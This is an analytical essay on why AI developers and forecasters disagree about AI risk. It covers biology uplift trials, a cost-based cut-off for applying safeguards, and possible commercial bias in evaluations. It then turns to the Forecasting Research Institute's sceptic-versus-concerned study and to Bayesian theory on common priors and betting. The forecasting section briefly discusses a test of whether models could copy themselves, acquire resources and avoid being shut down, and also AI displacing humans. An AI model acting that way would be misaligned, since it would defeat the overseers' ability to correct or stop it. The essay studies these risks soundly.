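The counts show roughly how much the main result should change anyone's mind. Four successes out of 77 and five out of 76 are about 2.6 times as probable if AI makes no difference as they are if AI doubles the success rate, using the best-fitting underlying rate for each hypothesis. Someone who considers only these two possibilities and starts with an 80% probability of a doubling should drop to 61%. Someone who starts at 10% should drop to 4%. The trial should therefore lower both people's estimates without changing which hypothesis either one favors.

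By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on written, computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies measured different things, so their results do not conflict, but evaluators may reasonably disagree about how much weight to give each.

The companies seem to have differed on this too. Google DeepMind considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories and found no evidence, across all its results, that Gemini 3 Pro would give enough help to cause severe harm. Panoplia's trial may be the one that Active Site published, since both compared novices with and without AI and received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial, which it did not name, and that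 the results "remain ambiguous". It added that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

### Equal posteriors and opposite decisions

Two teams can agree completely about such evidence and still make opposite decisions. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, c the cost of applying safeguards it doesn't need, and L the loss from failing to apply safeguards it does need. Both costs are measured against making the right choice. A team that applies the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and a team that doesn't has an expected cost of p × L. Applying them is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

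p > c / (c + L).

Suppose two teams both put the probability of danger at 10%, but one thinks a missed danger 4 times as costly as unneeded safeguards and the other thinks it 19 times as costly:

| | L is 4 times c | L is 19 times c |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 20% | 5% |
| Expected cost of applying safeguards | 0.9c | 0.9c |
| Expected cost of not applying them | 0.4c | 1.9c |
| Decision | Do not apply | Apply |

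Since these teams already agree about the danger, they would have to discuss the costs to settle their dispute.

L includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they prevented half as much harm as the more cautious team had thought, its L would fall to 9.5 times c and its cut-off would rise to about 9.5%. The team would still act at 10%, which is slightly above that cut-off.

The cost of safeguards can change too. Biology safeguards sometimes block harmless work, and the filters use extra computing power. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If c fell by 85% and the safeguards remained as effective, a cut-off of 20% would drop to 3.6%. The less cautious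 team would then apply them at 10%, without changing its opinion of the model.

Declaring a threshold crossed at a low cut-off does little to persuade others. If a team does so whenever it puts the probability of danger above 5%, other companies learn only that its estimate exceeds 5%. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

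### The policies in late 2026

Anthropic has since moved from doubt to judging that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It made this judgement "with some uncertainty" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and thought the model fell short of a higher threshold for creating novel weapons. According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy since February commits it to keep at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

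The safeguards now also depend on the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This fits the cut-off formula, because blocking a medical researcher's work does more harm than blocking a casual question, and vetting makes misuse less likely. A company can therefore reasonably make opposite decisions for different users while holding the same opinion of the model's abilities.

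OpenAI continued to treat uncertain cases as High. According to its system card, GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model to which OpenAI applied its safeguards for High cyber capability. By August 2026, OpenAI was also using the phrase "cannot rule out" about its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind added another type of threshold in April, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas of risk.

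### Whether commercial interest affects the probability too

A company's commercial interest may shape both the cut-off and the posterior, although the formula assumes that the posterior is an honest estimate and that values affect only the cut-off. A company that gives a lot of weight to lost sales and little to harm suffered by others will have a high cut-off, which outsiders can criticise as a matter of values. Its evaluators might also choose easier tests or interpret ambiguous results in favour of release, which would lower the posterior. If the cut-off is 20%, a team with an honest posterior of 10% will publish the same verdict as a team whose evidence supports 25% but which has persuaded itself that the figure is 15%.

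A company could gain from either verdict, as with the pace of Anthropic's research, because calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it. In the three precautionary decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted extra costs that they might have avoided by reading the evidence more favourably. This is only modest evidence against the simplest version of the objection, because Anthropic later described the costs of ASL-3 as "reasonable".

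Some of the evidence critics could cite concerns the burden of safeguards rather than the probability of danger. On 14 May 2025, days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by amending its policy so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises the company for breaking a 2023 promise to publicly define the next level of safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3. Neither the amendment nor the broken promise shows that Anthropic underestimated what the model could do.

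Google DeepMind's reversal on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is more relevant to the posterior. The company may well have been right, and further analysis is a good way to resolve doubt. But if companies re-examine only the verdicts they dislike, they will correct false alarms but not missed dangers. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weakness, because the company followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk. A record of every verdict a company re-examined would show whether it scrutinized verdicts that cleared a model as closely as those that did not.

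A company could separate its posterior probability of danger from its cut-off by publishing both and setting the cut-off before testing begins. Outside evaluators with no stake in the release could then state their own probability from the same results before hearing the company's. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports would be well placed to do this, because Anthropic already requires them to be free of major conflicts of interest. If the company's probabilities were consistently lower than the evaluators', the cut-off could not explain the difference.

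The company might still just have a different prior. To test this, its evaluators could assess both their own and rival companies' models, first with the names removed from the results and then with the names attached. An honest difference in priors about what test scores mean should affect every model alike. If the evaluators' probabilities fell only when they knew a model was their own, and they had no extra information to justify the change, commercial interest or loyalty would be the more likely explanation.

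Trials with people allow another check. They produce an answer, which most questions about dangerous abilities do not, so evaluators could predict each result before the trial started. One bad prediction would prove little, since experts and forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in Active Site's trial, which was far too high. But if a company's evaluators repeatedly underestimated how much their own models would help people in trials, and were accurate about other companies' models, their posteriors would be biased whatever their cut-off.

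## Forecasters who exchanged their reasons and still disagreed

Evaluators at rival companies see different test results and have different commercial interests, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to their disputes. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI and had no test results to withhold from each other. They spent eight weeks explaining their views and finished almost as far apart as they had started.

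### Eight weeks of argument

The project followed a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and others were specialists in subjects such as AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

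Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, so the institute recruited 22 people to discuss it in more depth in April and May 2023. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

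The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. According to the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the sceptics read a recommended series of essays on AI risk, and both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view.

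The forecasters were predicting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
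| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two ranges never overlapped. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave the political response to AI as their reason, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

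The remaining disagreement is larger than a gap of 20 percentage points suggests. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The forecasts also didn't move as they would have if the groups had shared a prior and trusted each other. In that case, once the sceptics had heard the other side and stayed near 0.1%, the concerned group's next forecasts should have averaged about 0.1% too, but the lowest was 2.4%.

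### What would have changed their minds

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. Nearly all those they pursued were due to be settled by 2030. The best of these for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group that evaluates dangerous capabilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

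Rosenberg and colleagues work through the effect on a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR reports them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

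These two would disagree more after a positive finding, because both would become more worried, but Yael's worry would grow much more. Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise estimate of 22% for the chance of a positive finding, and expected that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

The gap shrinks on average only if Yael is wrong about METR and the abilities are less likely to appear than Yael thinks. With Yael's own figure of 31.5%, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7, which is where it started. This is because nobody who reasons consistently can expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction.

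The median sceptic said that such a finding would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening. Other popular topics, such as whether AI would speed up economic growth by 2030, made no difference to the median member's forecast in either group. Different expectations about the next few years therefore explained little of the disagreement.

Different expectations about later centuries explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Despite this difference, the groups gave similar answers when the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI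 over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups were sometimes badly wrong about AI. The experts had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

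In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also started a monthly panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In its early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed and scale of those effects. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, describes the first repeat of a question from the panel's opening round, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions can show whether forecasters converge as evidence comes in, which is a separate question from whether discussion makes them converge.

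### A better test of hidden information, with gaps

The 2023 project tests the hidden-information explanation better than a dispute between evaluators can. No company could redact what the participants told each other. They all forecast the same carefully defined event, gave probabilities instead of verdicts, and could read each other's numbers and reasons. In a survey afterwards, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group listed them itself. If secrecy were the main cause of disagreement, their forecasts should have moved much closer together than they did.

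The forecasters may still have had information that they couldn't pass on. Someone who has trained AI models for years has impressions that won't fit into a forum post, as does someone who has made hundreds of predictions and seen how they turned out. These impressions are private evidence, even though nobody is hiding them. But private evidence alone should not keep people who share a prior and trust each other from agreeing.

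But the two groups did not trust each other in this way. For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic would not move at all. A sceptic with an unusual prior but a high opinion of these researchers would have taken their change of heart as a sign of new evidence, so differing priors alone don't account for this answer. (Participants spent only about ten minutes on it, and a forecast of 0.1% has little room to fall.)

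The institute also chose people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how often an open exchange of reasons brings people's views closer. The project concerned the year 2100, whereas evaluators argue about a model that already exists and that they could test again. It shows that a very large disagreement can persist without secrecy, but not that disputes between evaluators persist for the same reason.

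### Whether rational people can have different priors

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups hardly changed their views because they "started with different priors" and discussion gave them little new evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

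A rough calculation shows how much the choice of what to count can matter. Aumann's coin formula, (h + 1) / (n + 2), gives the chance of an event that has happened h times in n trials. Humanity has survived for about 3,000 centuries, so someone who counts centuries gets a 1/3,002, or 0.03%, chance of extinction in the next one. Suppose someone else counts ten species that met a more intelligent rival, and finds that four of them died out (an invented figure). That person gets 5/12, or 42%. Both people could know all these facts and still disagree about which count is relevant.

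The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that differences like this have no rational basis, and that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. If two people have always had the same information and still disagree, neither can point to anything the other has missed. In his 1976 paper, Aumann attributed this view, known as the common prior assumption, to Harsanyi.

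Aumann also remarked there that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view. People who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, and if a common prior would prevent this, perhaps they don't have one. He did not think this conclusive, because such people might instead suspect each other of bias, such as the errors that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. Tversky had also suggested to him that people may disregard information they find unpleasant.

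The forecasters had such suspicions. One sceptic wrote that the concerned group spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity", while concerned participants thought the sceptics relied too heavily on historical precedent. Karger and colleagues also favour bias as an explanation of the 2022 results. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling in ideal reasoners, but less so in people who look for confirmation of what they already think when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

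Stephen Morris took the other side in 1995, arguing that public disagreement among apparently rational people is so common that an assumption which rules it out will "fail to explain important features of the world" (quoted in Lederman). He also asked why economists should demand an explanation when rational people differ in their priors, since they don't demand one when rational people differ in their tastes. One reply is that a taste can't be false. A forecaster who says 20% and one who says 0.12% are trying to get the same fact right, so each has some reason to worry that the other is closer.

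In 1998 Faruk Gul questioned whether the prior means anything. In Aumann's model, people have a prior and then receive information, but real people never go through a stage at which they have beliefs and no information. Nobody can say what Blake and Yael would have thought about AI before they knew anything. Aumann replied that the common prior assumption means that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only", and that it has consequences for what people believe now. One can check those consequences without reconstructing an earlier stage.

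### The betting test

Those consequences concern bets. Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg each proved a version of the result. If there are finitely many states, people's current beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when no bet exists that they all expect to profit from in every state. If such a bet does exist, it is common knowledge that the bet appeals to all sides.

Let f(ω) be the amount that person 2 pays person 1 in state ω, which is negative if person 1 pays person 2. Both want the bet in every state if person 1's expected value of f is always positive and person 2's is always negative. If they have a common prior, averaging person 1's expectations over all the states, weighted by that prior, gives the overall average of f, which must then be positive. Averaging person 2's expectations the same way gives the same overall average, which must then be negative. The average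 cannot be both, so no bet can appeal to both people in every state if they have a common prior.

The proof in the other direction is geometric. Many priors could have led to a person's current beliefs, because those beliefs don't determine how probable each cell of their partition was beforehand. Any mixture of two of these priors is another, so they form a shape without dents or holes. If the two people's shapes don't overlap, a flat surface can separate them, and its equation gives the payments for a bet that both people want.

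Suppose two evaluators put the chance that a model has some dangerous ability at 20% and 60%, and these numbers are common knowledge. A contract that pays $100 if an agreed trial finds the ability is worth $20 to the first evaluator and $60 to the second. If the second buys it from the first for $40, each expects to gain $20. It is common knowledge that both expect to gain, so in Aumann's model they cannot have a common prior. A broker could exploit them by buying the contract from the first for $25 and selling it to the second for $55, making $30 whatever the trial finds.

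It would be different if they had a common prior and had not yet heard each other's numbers. Suppose both started at 40% and then ran separate tests, whose results are independent once one knows whether the model has the ability. One result moved its evaluator down to 20% and the other moved its evaluator up to 60%. When they compare numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, and both arrive at

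(2/3 × 3/8 × 9/4) = 9/16 in odds, or 36%.

At a price of $40, the buyer now expects to lose $4 and backs out. At any price below $36, the seller does.

In practice, two people who agree to a bet have given much weaker evidence that their priors differ. Each may have failed to consider why the other was willing to bet, as people in laboratory experiments also tend to do. In the example, two careless evaluators with the same prior would trade at $40 because they failed to update properly on each other's willingness to trade.

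People also bet for reasons unrelated to the odds. A company's evaluator might bet to show confidence publicly. An employee with shares in the company might want a contract that pays out if the model proves dangerous, to offset the loss on the shares. Refusing to bet is also poor evidence of a common prior, since many people dislike risk or don't gamble.

The forecasters' question about METR would have made a fairly good bet. The median concerned participant gave a positive finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%, so if a contract paying $100 were priced at $13, each would have expected to gain $12. However, Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people may picture different things when they read such a question. Someone who fears AI may imagine a model that resists a government's attempts to turn it off, while someone who doesn't may imagine one that barely satisfies the wording.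 They would then be betting on different events. A bet on the main question would be worse still, because nobody could collect their winnings after human extinction.

### Where the priors came from

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2006 that two people with different priors cannot agree on how they came to have those priors and remain consistent. Standard models treat priors as given and leave out what people believe about where their priors came from. Hanson adds a "pre-prior", which assigns probabilities both to the event and to the priors that each person might have ended up with. A person is consistent in his sense only if their actual prior equals their pre-prior conditioned on who got which prior.

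Suppose that the evaluators at 20% and 60% have the same evidence, and that both their pre-priors give a 40% chance that the model has the ability. They then learn that their estimates differ because a random shuffle of genes made one of them complacent and the other anxious. The shuffle had nothing to do with the model, so learning its result gives neither of them a reason to move away from 40%.

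The anxious evaluator could stay at 60% only by believing that this outcome of the shuffle was 2.25 times as likely if the model had the ability as if it did not, and the complacent one could stay at 20% only by believing it was 0.375 times as likely. Neither belief about genes is sensible, and the two contradict each other, so the evaluators can keep their priors only if they disagree about how they got them.

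Nobody has ever held a pre-prior, so Gul's objection applies at least as strongly to Hanson's pre-priors as to ordinary priors. Two people might also have different pre-priors. But Hanson's argument still sets a demanding standard for anyone who defends a disagreement by saying "we just have different priors". They need some reason to think that whatever gave them their prior tracked the truth better than whatever gave the other person theirs.

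Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may have shaped how their participants reason. A superforecaster could answer Hanson by citing a record of accurate predictions, though mostly about geopolitics and no more than two years ahead, and an AI researcher could cite knowledge of the technology. But the two groups did about equally well on the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament. Unless one side can show that its way of thinking works better for predicting the distant future, Hanson's argument gives both a reason to be less sure of their starting points.

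### Disagreeing with a shared prior

Harsanyi's view may also be compatible with disagreement. Morris's objection assumes that a common prior would rule out open disagreement, but Lederman showed in 2014 that it need not. Aumann's proof requires common knowledge of the prior people share, and common knowledge that they update by conditioning, update only on truths, and know what they know. Lederman weakens these assumptions one at a time and finds a disagreement in each case. In one example, two people have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is, and their probabilities remain at 2/3 and 1/2.

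His example about conditioning is the most relevant to the forecasters. It has six equally likely states, numbered 1 to 6. The event A is {1,6}, and the true state is 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} | {1,2}, {3,4,5,6} |
| Correct posteriors for A | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4 |
| Posteriors they would announce | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Person 2 would make a mistake in states 3 to 6, by giving state 6 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, but makes no mistake in the true state. There, both people have conditioned correctly on the same prior. Each person's announced number would be the same in every state, so both numbers are common knowledge, yet they still differ, at 1/3 and 1/2.

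They still disagree because person 1 can't rule out state 3. Person 2 would have said "1/2" in that state too, by mistake, so person 1 learns nothing from the announcement. If person 2 were certain to reason correctly, person 1 could infer from "1/2" that the state was not 3, and would move to 1/2 as well. The suspicion of bias that Aumann described is enough to sustain the disagreement, even though the actual reasoning is faultless. Similarly, if a sceptic thinks that someone from a close-knit group of worried people would have said 20% whatever the evidence, the sceptic will learn nothing from hearing "20%", even from someone who worked it out carefully.

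These two people would also be willing to bet with each other at any price between a third and a half of the payout. The betting test would therefore imply that they have no common prior, although in the true state they have one and use it properly. This is because the test depends on what they would believe in every state, including those in which person 2 makes a mistake.

The possibility of error has to be large to explain a large gap, as the sum from the proof of Aumann's theorem shows. Suppose that one person, with posterior q₁, always conditions correctly. The other has posterior q₂ and might go wrong in states that make up a share u of the prior probability within the relevant cell of the meet. If x is the probability of A in those states, then

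q₁ = (1 − u) × q₂ + u × x.

In Lederman's example u is 2/3 and x is 1/4, which gives the correct 1/3. For the forecasters' final medians of 20% and 0.12%, u must be at least 20% if only the sceptic might be unreliable, and more than 99% if only the concerned participant might be. For the evaluators at 20% and 60%, u must be at least half if only the evaluator at 20% might be unreliable, and at least two thirds if only the one at 60% might be. A slight suspicion that the other side reasons badly would not be enough to sustain disagreements this large between people with a common prior.
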